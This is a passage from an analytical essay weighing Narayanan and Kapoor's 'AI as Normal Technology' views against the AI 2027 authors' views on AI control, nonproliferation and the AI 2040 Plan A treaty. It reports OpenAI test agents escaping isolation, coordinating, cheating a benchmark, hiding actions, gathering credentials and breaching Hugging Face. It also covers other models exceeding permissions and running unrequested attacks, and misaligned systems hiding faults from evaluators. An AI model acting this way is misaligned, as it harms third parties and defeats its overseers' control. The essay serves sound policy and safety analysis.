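They think this is feasible for several reasons. They don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage, because they can examine a model from the inside. They also expect organisations to extend trust in stages. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down at once, so a system that took orders so literally would never be put in charge of anything important.

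The last reason is commercial, since customers won't pay for AI that makes too many mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead. Its rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and market forces did not make companies careful. They also concede that a very large company might do enormous damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

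The step about trust in stages is probably the weakest, because it describes only careful customers. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander recalls that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, once called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The step also leaves out the developer, who has the system before any customer does and may deliberately test its most dangerous capabilities.

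### Why the AI 2027 authors expect control to fail

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that control can work on weaker systems. Alexander calls such early measures invaluable because they gain time, and in "AI 2027" a mediocre control system is part of the reason humanity survives. The two sides disagree about what happens when AI becomes far more capable than people.

Alexander argues that ordinary computer security depends on simplifying assumptions. These are that defenders know which programs they can trust, and that attackers won't spend a government's resources on one victim and can't overturn the legal system that makes hacking a crime. He thinks a hostile superintelligence would make all of these assumptions false. He cites computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password protects people from everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Spy agencies do face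 opponents like Mossad. Even with good computer security, they worry about whether their employees are loyal, and alignment is the AI equivalent of that loyalty.

The comparison with Mossad shows how badly ordinary defences would do against such an opponent, but it doesn't show that AI will become one. Mossad already has money, staff and a state behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this power, and they want to keep power from AI. The analogy therefore works only if a highly capable AI would gain power despite the restrictions, which is the point in dispute. Alexander also doesn't say how capable an AI would have to be before control stopped working, so his claim would be hard to test before it mattered.

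Alignment has a similar weakness, since a system able to defeat every attempt at control could presumably also pass every test of its alignment. Both camps need a way to find out what a system is doing, which may be why they agreed so easily on a list of research.

The two sides give catastrophic misalignment very different weight. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. Alexander compares this to early March 2020, when some commentators played down Covid because the worst forecasts relied on assumptions nobody had yet proved. He objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. That is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but a weaker one against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, which is to study the risk and build defences that would help against an attack whatever its cause.

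### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, left messages for each other and divided up the work. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

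The agents were trying to do well on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

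Misunderstood instructions don't explain what happened. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then noted that the attack might still lead to a solution. Another agent paused for a similar reason, and a third told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop this. One team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back in contact on 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding the affected system. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. By the time OpenAI began stopping the tests, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research computing clusters.

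Three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had previously debated Narayanan on whether AI progress has a speed limit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. In *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the Indian Express reports that some agents tried to interfere with the scoring, while others explored ways to hide part of what they had done. The reviewers did not assess the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which fell outside the period covered by their data.

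OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It quarantined the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs, tightened its security and set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, so the company, at least, does not see the two as alternatives.

Other developers had similar problems on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during internal tests, and that nobody had noticed for months, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. CBS News reports that Meta also disclosed a case.

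### What each camp could claim from the breach

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the breach as a series of ordinary failures. OpenAI reduced the safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution, and failed to pass a warning to the people who needed it. A company can correct all of these failures without solving alignment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had "gone rogue" because, in his view, it had cheated to do what it was asked to do.

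Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They worry that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour will overlook the managers who designed its surroundings, and so help the company defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the breach. The breach also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of when markets fail, because it partly damaged another company. They want regulation where a business can leave others to suffer the harm from its poor safety.

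But the breach counts heavily against the claim that control is not particularly hard. OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any organisation that will ever deploy AI, yet the agents were back in contact on the day it finished its repair. Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument also has to hold for organisations with fewer resources, such as hospitals and local councils.

The origin of the behaviour could support AI 2027. OpenAI found that both unauthorised communication and cheating by probing its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had reinforced the cheating, which may have made the later attack more likely. Staff discovered this after the incident, using monitoring they had improved with what they learned from it. This closely matches the prediction in point 6 that evaluations will often miss misalignment.

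Some agents at OpenAI also stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. In a thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible tries to take over the world's resources, because power helps with almost any goal. The agents took a small step of the same kind, from a narrow goal to gathering power, before anyone had deployed their model. This finding is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the paperclip story relies on dubious assumptions about how people deploy technology.

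Still, none of this shows that control must fail against superhuman systems. The agents got in each other's way, and OpenAI could shut down the tests once it understood what was happening. Nobody learned how well OpenAI's full set of safeguards would have worked. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also separates the models' ability to carry out the attack, which Epoch had expected from earlier tests, from the fact that they used it just to cheat on a benchmark. Better control could have prevented the attack without removing the models' tendency to attempt one.

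### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This looks a lot like the staged trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A system failed an early test, and its developer gave up a valuable launch instead of releasing it. The episode is also evidence that evaluations can catch some misalignment, which is consistent with point 6.

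"AI 2027" would give more weight to the fact that the problem was still there. OpenAI had promised stricter alignment requirements in August, but in September it had a new model that still overstepped its limits. Deciding not to sell a model also doesn't stop the company from using it internally, which "AI 2027" treats as the greater concern.

By early December OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use outside the company. A model that passes a test its predecessor failed may be better aligned, or it may misbehave in ways the test doesn't cover. Anyone who takes point 6 seriously would want more evidence than a passing result.

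### Point 7 in practice

Point 7 is a rule about what people should allow. The agents took over a computing cluster at OpenAI without anyone allowing it, and that takeover is close to the first example on the signatories' list. A company could therefore follow the rule in every decision and still lose control of its data centre. To be of much use, the rule also needs to cover what a system could take without permission.

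People can also give up a decision without formally handing it over. Alexander mentions reports from April 2025 that US tariff rates might have come from a chatbot, because the formula made little sense but matched what four popular AI models suggested. The US government denied it. If the reports were right, AI supplied the substance of an important government decision, but an official still signed off on it, so AI had no autonomous control in the sense of point 7. The signatories list nuclear weapons as an example, but Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument for control doesn't cover them because their essay explicitly excludes military AI.

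Technology companies are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research under human supervision, which is far from running the company. But the share of work AI does matters less than whether supervisors notice problems and can overrule the system. The attack on Hugging Face took a few days, while a person would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read the 70,000 messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, even at ten seconds each.

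Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. Supervisors will therefore rely on other AI systems for much of the monitoring, and under point 6 they should treat those systems as possibly misaligned too.

In a footnote to point 7, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen write that it may eventually make sense to hand important responsibilities to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned, adequately controlled or both. They add that nobody is close to that level of assurance. They fear AI more than the other camp does, yet they are the ones who can imagine putting it in charge. The footnote does not specify who would judge whether a system has met the standard. The developer would be a poor choice because it would have the most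 to gain from a pass.

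## Nonproliferation or resilience

In point 10 of the joint statement, both camps agree that it is generally good for AI products and services to spread through the economy. People get many of the benefits straight away, and everyone learns more about what AI does well and badly. Kapoor and colleagues also expect wider use to help defenders, who can work out how to use AI against cyberattacks and other threats, including those that AI makes worse. For example, a hospital's security staff might use a model to find weaknesses in its software before a criminal does.

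Someone could want AI in every hospital and still want the weights of the most powerful models locked away. A hospital can rent a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them or close the account. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

None of the joint statement's points covers nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models in order to reduce risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation in favour of resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The AI Futures Project wants some nonproliferation, though less than a reader of "AI 2027" might expect.

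### No equivalent of uranium

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These efforts worked as well as they did because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable physical constraint on AI, because the core techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best models within months.

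"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even a very expensive training run costs little by the standards of a government or a rich company. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. Inspectors might be able to monitor a few giant data centres, but this gets harder as smaller ones become capable of the same training.

This comparison somewhat understates how useful chips are for nonproliferation. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments can count chips to work out who could train a new frontier model. But chips are a much weaker barrier once the model exists, because stolen weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied as often as the thief likes.

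Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation relies on a single point of failure. If someone leaks the weights, or a rival learns to train an equally good model, the main defence fails at once. They add that nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies. When thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research also needs deep access to models, which only those companies' researchers would have.

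Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the controls to escalate. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. That would need a licensing system, and officials could end up deciding what research people may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of strong controls where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries.

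One of their historical examples is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, which points the other way. Encryption is a rather favourable precedent for their side, because it mainly protects the people who use it. A model that can break into a company's network also has legitimate uses, but the harm it could do is much more direct.

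### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It may be precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect but have not yet seen. It may burden those who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal could misuse. And it may bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

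If Congress banned companies from publishing the weights of frontier models, the ban would have the first two marks but not the third. If a president imposed the same ban by emergency order, it would have all three. Paying for better security in hospitals would have none.

The marks are useful for comparing measures, but they make some ordinary rules look suspicious. A law that limits sales of explosives also burdens sellers because of what a few buyers might do. Most people accept that law because explosives are dangerous and have few everyday uses, so much of the argument about AI depends on how dangerous it is and how much people would lose without it.

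Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restrictions, such as voluntary testing before release, and acknowledge that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They now describe US export controls on AI chips as "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. In 2025, they gave export controls as an example of the nonproliferation they wanted policymakers to reject. Countries may restrict exports to protect a technological lead, but Narayanan and Kapoor still don't think chip controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

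### Defences outside the model

The case for resilience starts from the limited context available to any model. For example, a criminal who wants to trick an office worker into giving up a password could ask an AI system to summarise the worker's public posts, then to write a friendly email about the worker's hobby, and finally to build a login page. Each request could come from an honest marketing department. Only the criminal's own software combines the results into an attack, so the model can't reliably identify which requests to refuse.

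"AI as Normal Technology" puts the main defences against misuse such as phishing outside the model, in email filters, web browsers, operating systems and staff training. These protect workers whether a person or a machine wrote the phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that trying to make the model judge people's intentions can backfire. A chatbot would judge better if it could read its users' web history, but then it would hold a lot of private data that someone could steal, and AI systems would have gained more access and autonomy in the name of safety.

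"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main precedent for resilience from cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing patches. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software testers also built fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software to see what breaks. Fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. They still became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers to test open-source software.

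Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. The comparison with fuzzers also covers only part of what AI can now do. Fuzzers only find flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes go on to take over AISI's entire simulated company network. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but someone still has to fix them on every affected machine.

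For biological weapons, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends making it harder to turn information into an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

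Much of this is also nonproliferation, applied to materials instead of models. Screening DNA orders works because customers have to go through a limited number of suppliers, which is close to the kind of physical bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks. Suppliers may well be a better place for controls than models, but this approach to biosecurity still depends on a bottleneck, and it would be less effective if small laboratory machines let people make DNA without placing an order.

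### What the AI Futures Project recommends

"AI 2027" is a forecast, so it is a poor guide to its authors' policy views. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in the story, but this does not necessarily mean the authors favour strict secrecy. They set out what they want in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. It centres on a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down.

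Under the plan, governments and companies would guard model weights closely and publish almost everything else. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls for security that could stop a nation state from stealing the weights, because a leak would help secret projects and make misuse easier. The supplement says neither outcome would be "necessarily fatal", but that such security will probably become necessary once AI matches top human experts.

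They would enforce this partly by limiting data leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a model with two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance. All outgoing data would also go into a public database, so the thief would have to disguise the weights.

Algorithms would get almost no protection. The project wants frontier companies to publish their code, documentation and experiments almost immediately, so that outside experts can check whether a model is safe and companies have less reason to race for secret methods. It also considers algorithms extremely hard to protect, guessing that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, and about 14% even if researchers had to stay on site and could not send anything out. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this, since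 they also think that knowledge of how to build AI will spread whatever governments do.

The public would keep access to frontier models but not get their weights. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project advises against releasing the weights, for two reasons. A secret project could use a strong open-weight model to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone can easily strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

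The ban isn't a firm condition of the plan, though. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that banning advanced open-weight models would force nearly everyone to use computers that governments can monitor. If businesses and politicians relied on AI for advice, officials could read almost anything that mattered. One of the plan's authors replied that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban", and with much more private use. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander doubts that open-weight AI can last in the long run but would rather wait and see than use political capital to ban it now.

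A commenter on the plan's announcement wanted to go further, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for sharing advanced results, as with some work on radar and nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was open to it only if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage.

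The plan would still give officials considerable power over research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a critic from Google DeepMind who feared that elites would decide what people may study. It confirms that American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions", but stresses that the evidence behind each ban would be public. Publishing the evidence would make a bad ban easier to challenge, but it wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's question about where the bans would stop.

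The group is least certain about chips. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, Nick Marsh recommends a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with his post, but it isn't an official position. Marsh is unsure whether chip export controls do more good than harm. They could deny China a lot of computing power if AI advances quickly, but they also encourage smuggling, which makes a registry less reliable, and push China to develop its own chips. He is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment, and about allowing exports of chips with built-in ways to verify their location or use.

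Marsh lists highly secure data centres among the policies he is uncertain about, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". A company that is hard to spy on can more easily hide an intelligence explosion. Plan A addresses this by combining secure weights with open research. People close to the AI Futures Project are no stricter on chip exports than Narayanan and Kapoor. Both groups are more hesitant than Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, who want tighter controls.

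### The case for keeping the strongest models scarce

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay responds to Derek Thompson, who shares their view that AI has so far affected jobs gradually. By their account, he disagrees with them about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it gains dangerous abilities that its developers don't foresee. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

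Thompson's argument relies on a real gap between Narayanan and Kapoor's economic case and their safety case. They acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without the slow reorganisation that firms have to go through. Slow diffusion therefore gives little protection against misuse, and their safety case has to rest on defenders coping well enough. In their essay, they criticise Thompson for not specifying which restrictions he has in mind.

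Plan A argues that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker. A software company can send the same patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but nobody can patch the human immune system that way. A new disease might spread before anyone had developed, made and distributed a vaccine. Its authors worry especially about mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. They would rather prevent such an attack than limit the damage, though they still want substantial defences.

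Another argument for keeping a model closed at first is that a company can still publish it six months later, but can't take it back once it's published. Waiting is therefore valuable if people are likely to learn something important in the meantime. But it also deprives researchers and small firms of a tool for six months, and some of them would have used it to improve their defences.

These arguments are compatible with the case for resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's whole picture of AI but concedes that their policy conclusions may be right. Its author thinks AI is so unusual that defenders shouldn't slow down while their adversaries speed up, but also wants the United States and its allies to control where the technology goes, which is hard to do without some nonproliferation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers open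 their models in tiers, depending on how well they have demonstrated safety. This makes sense for models below the frontier, but at the frontier it leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as demonstrating safety.

### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on a closed model mainly helps until an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Astral Codex Ten estimates about six months in general.

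Defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and get people to install them in that time. Installation is often slow. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted English hospitals about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of known exploited flaws. About 8% were still open after a year.

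Suppose trusted defenders get a new model early and spend two months finding flaws and writing patches. Organisations then install the patches, closing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days.

| Lag before open-weight models catch up | Time left to install patches | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 61 days | 46% |
| 6 months | 122 days | 21% |
| 7 months | 152 days | 15% |

This rough calculation underestimates how long the slowest organisations take to patch. It assumes a constant rate, which would leave only 1% of flaws open after a year, whereas Verizon found 8%. But it shows that a restriction lasting a few months is useful. The benefit also depends heavily on the defenders. Finishing the patches one month sooner would cut the first figure from 46% to 32% under the same restriction.

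The organisations that remain exposed are likely to be those Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. A longer restriction would help them somewhat, but many need money and staff to install the patches, and without those they could be just as exposed in a year.

The lag isn't fixed either. Open-weight developers can train on closed models' outputs, so restricting a closed model may also slow its imitators. Chip controls could slow them too, while a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could nearly eliminate the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor think the damage would then be greatest in a society that had relied on scarcity and neglected its other defences.

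The same lag of a few months would matter much more if AI research accelerated as AI 2027 predicts. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated for cyber capabilities in February 2026, an open-weight model four months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the best closed model could. In the trajectory that Plan A is meant to avoid, AI would go from matching top experts at nearly everything to superintelligence in two months. A developer with a four-month lead could then have a superintelligence before anyone else had an expert-level system, and anyone who stole that developer's weights could eliminate the lead overnight. The measured lag is therefore a good reason to invest in resilience if progress is gradual, but to guard weights if it isn't.

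### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic is one of two AI companies that have tried limited releases. In April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses before models this capable became common. This is close to the short restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They call Glasswing important but insufficient on its own.

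*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* recommends that every developer follow a similar process and argues that the programme has already helped, because people learned about the jump in cyber capabilities in advance. This warning was useful, but it doesn't show that many systems became safer. To show that, someone would have to count the flaws that partners found and check how many organisations had installed the patches by the time other models caught up.

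OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly caught up on cyber benchmarks, which suggests that one company's restraint may last only until a competitor's next release. No catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, but this is weaker evidence about whether the restriction was needed, since Glasswing's partners might have fixed the worst flaws in time, or attackers might have been slow to use the new models. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held, open-weight models should have reached Mythos Preview's level on cyber tasks between August and November 2026.

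OpenAI restricted one capability instead of a whole model. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level, and then began to release it widely. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions over time.

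This keeps most of the benefits described in point 10, because a teacher or an accountant loses nothing. It disadvantages honest defenders who are not on OpenAI's list. A small hospital's only IT worker may need the restricted features as much as a large security company does, but is much less likely to get them. The arrangement also works only while OpenAI controls the weights, because a thief who had them could run Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. When AISI tested an early version without those safeguards, it carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

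In a limited release, someone has to decide who can be trusted with the model, and so far that has mostly been the developer. Executive Order 14409 also gives the US government a role in testing models' cyber capabilities, through classified tests, and in selecting "trusted partners" for early access. Agencies do both internally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which describes a project to develop independent assessment and published criteria for partners. Published criteria would help smaller defenders by showing them how to qualify. They would also make the scheme less extraordinary on Narayanan and Kapoor's scale, because outsiders could hold officials to the rules.

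### What would settle the dispute

Repeated measurements of the lag would help most. If open-weight models fell a year or more behind on cyber tasks, a restriction would give even fairly slow organisations time to install patches, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it gains only "a few months" would no longer be true. If the lag shrank to less than two months, open-weight models would catch up before the defenders in the example above had finished writing their patches. AISI could track the lag by testing each new open-weight model on the same simulated networks it uses for closed ones.

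The balance between attack and defence is harder to measure, and it probably differs by field. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, so a useful next test would give attackers and defenders the same model and see which side won. Real incidents matter more than tests. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview and successful attacks on schools and hospitals didn't rise much over the following year, that would be good evidence for resilience in cybersecurity. It would be of very little help in judging resilience to biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic and waiting for statistics would be too dangerous.

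Governments may not pay for resilience. It needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act on warnings. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay, the federal response to AI's cyber risks included a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination. A president can restrict an AI company far more quickly, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, and the company bears most of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will eventually have to impose such restrictions anyway, with worse results.

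Resilience, the policy "AI as Normal Technology" prefers, depends on the kind of government the paper says the United States lacks. This is the most awkward part of its case. Strict nonproliferation would also need a capable government, with inspectors to track chips and investigators to stop smuggling, but a short restriction on one model needs much less. A government that won't pay for hospital security may still be able to restrict a model long enough to give hospitals a few months' warning, though many of them won't have the staff to act on it.

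## Whether to slow AI development by international agreement

The limited releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra gave defenders a few months at best, and each depended on a single company's restraint. During 2026 several groups asked for a slowdown that would cover everyone, including employees of AI companies in their July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei made a similar case in September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for others, but it may fall behind a rival if it slows down alone.

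The most detailed proposal is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project also published in July. It presents the group's recommendation as a year-by-year story, in which an international agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the story, the US government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the authors think they would. More than a dozen technical supplements accompany it.

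### What the two countries would limit

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, speaking only for himself, explains the plan and why China would accept. Chinese leaders share some of the American worries about AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

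First, both countries declare where their AI chips are and stop all new training runs for about six months. People can keep using existing models. Training then resumes under a ban on what Kokotajlo calls "crazy intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research as fast as they can. The two governments set a limit on how capable new models may be, and raise it together. They also try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because giant data centres are easier to monitor than work on algorithms.

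In the mid-2030s they stop again, once AI matches top human experts in essentially every profession. Companies may make more copies of it but may not make it smarter. Researchers use these AIs to work on alignment and keep them in guarded data centres, where independently trained AIs monitor one another. If nobody solves alignment, the halt continues indefinitely.

Kokotajlo explains why he wants years for this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. A misaligned system that understood its situation might hide its faults until it was too late to fix them, so developers could not rely on testing and correcting as they went. They might also have to abandon several training runs and start over with a different design. He doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that a very large number of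 trustworthy, expert-level AIs might do it in a few years.

Around 2040, people become confident enough in the AIs to give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

### How they would check, and who could look

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced AI chips would track new chips to licensed data centres. Customer records and the size of existing data centres would help them find older chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would regulate its own companies, but the other could verify what those companies were doing.

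Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre. That is small compared with what the industry spends on data centres, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The checks depend on separating data centres that run approved models for customers from those that train new models and run experiments. Conversations with a chatbot could stay private, although only models behind the frontier would get full privacy. Companies would have to keep logs when AI did dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. In the research centres, almost everything except the weights and some of the data would be open. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, anyone could buy computing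 time there and experiment on a half-trained model, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

The authors considered letting only American and Chinese auditors see inside AI projects. They preferred publication mainly because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials who can't share what they know would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Publication could also help people monitor how AI reasons. At present, a company might develop AI that no longer reasons in readable text because it fears a competitor will do so first. If every competitor could see and copy the new method at once, the company would make its AI harder to monitor and gain no lasting advantage.

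The supplement also lists some drawbacks of full transparency. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could no longer keep the results private. The supplement predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch will oppose full transparency because it helps rivals catch up.

One of Kokotajlo's aims is to help rivals catch up. He wants several companies in several countries to have similarly good AI, so that no chief executive or president controls the only powerful systems. He also complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be better for the world if they automated those last. Countries that join the deal later would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

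### What happens if someone cheats

If China hid the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't trace, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If declared computing power doubled every year while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to about 0.05% in five years. But the secret project would benefit greatly from reading everyone else's published algorithms. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

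An open breakdown of the deal would be a bigger problem. By then the world would have many more chips than in 2029, perhaps ten or even a hundred times as many by Kokotajlo's estimate, so a new race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. Under the plan, the data centres built since the deal began would therefore be destroyed. China would build its new ones in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. In another version of the plan, each country would have a kill switch for the other's machines.

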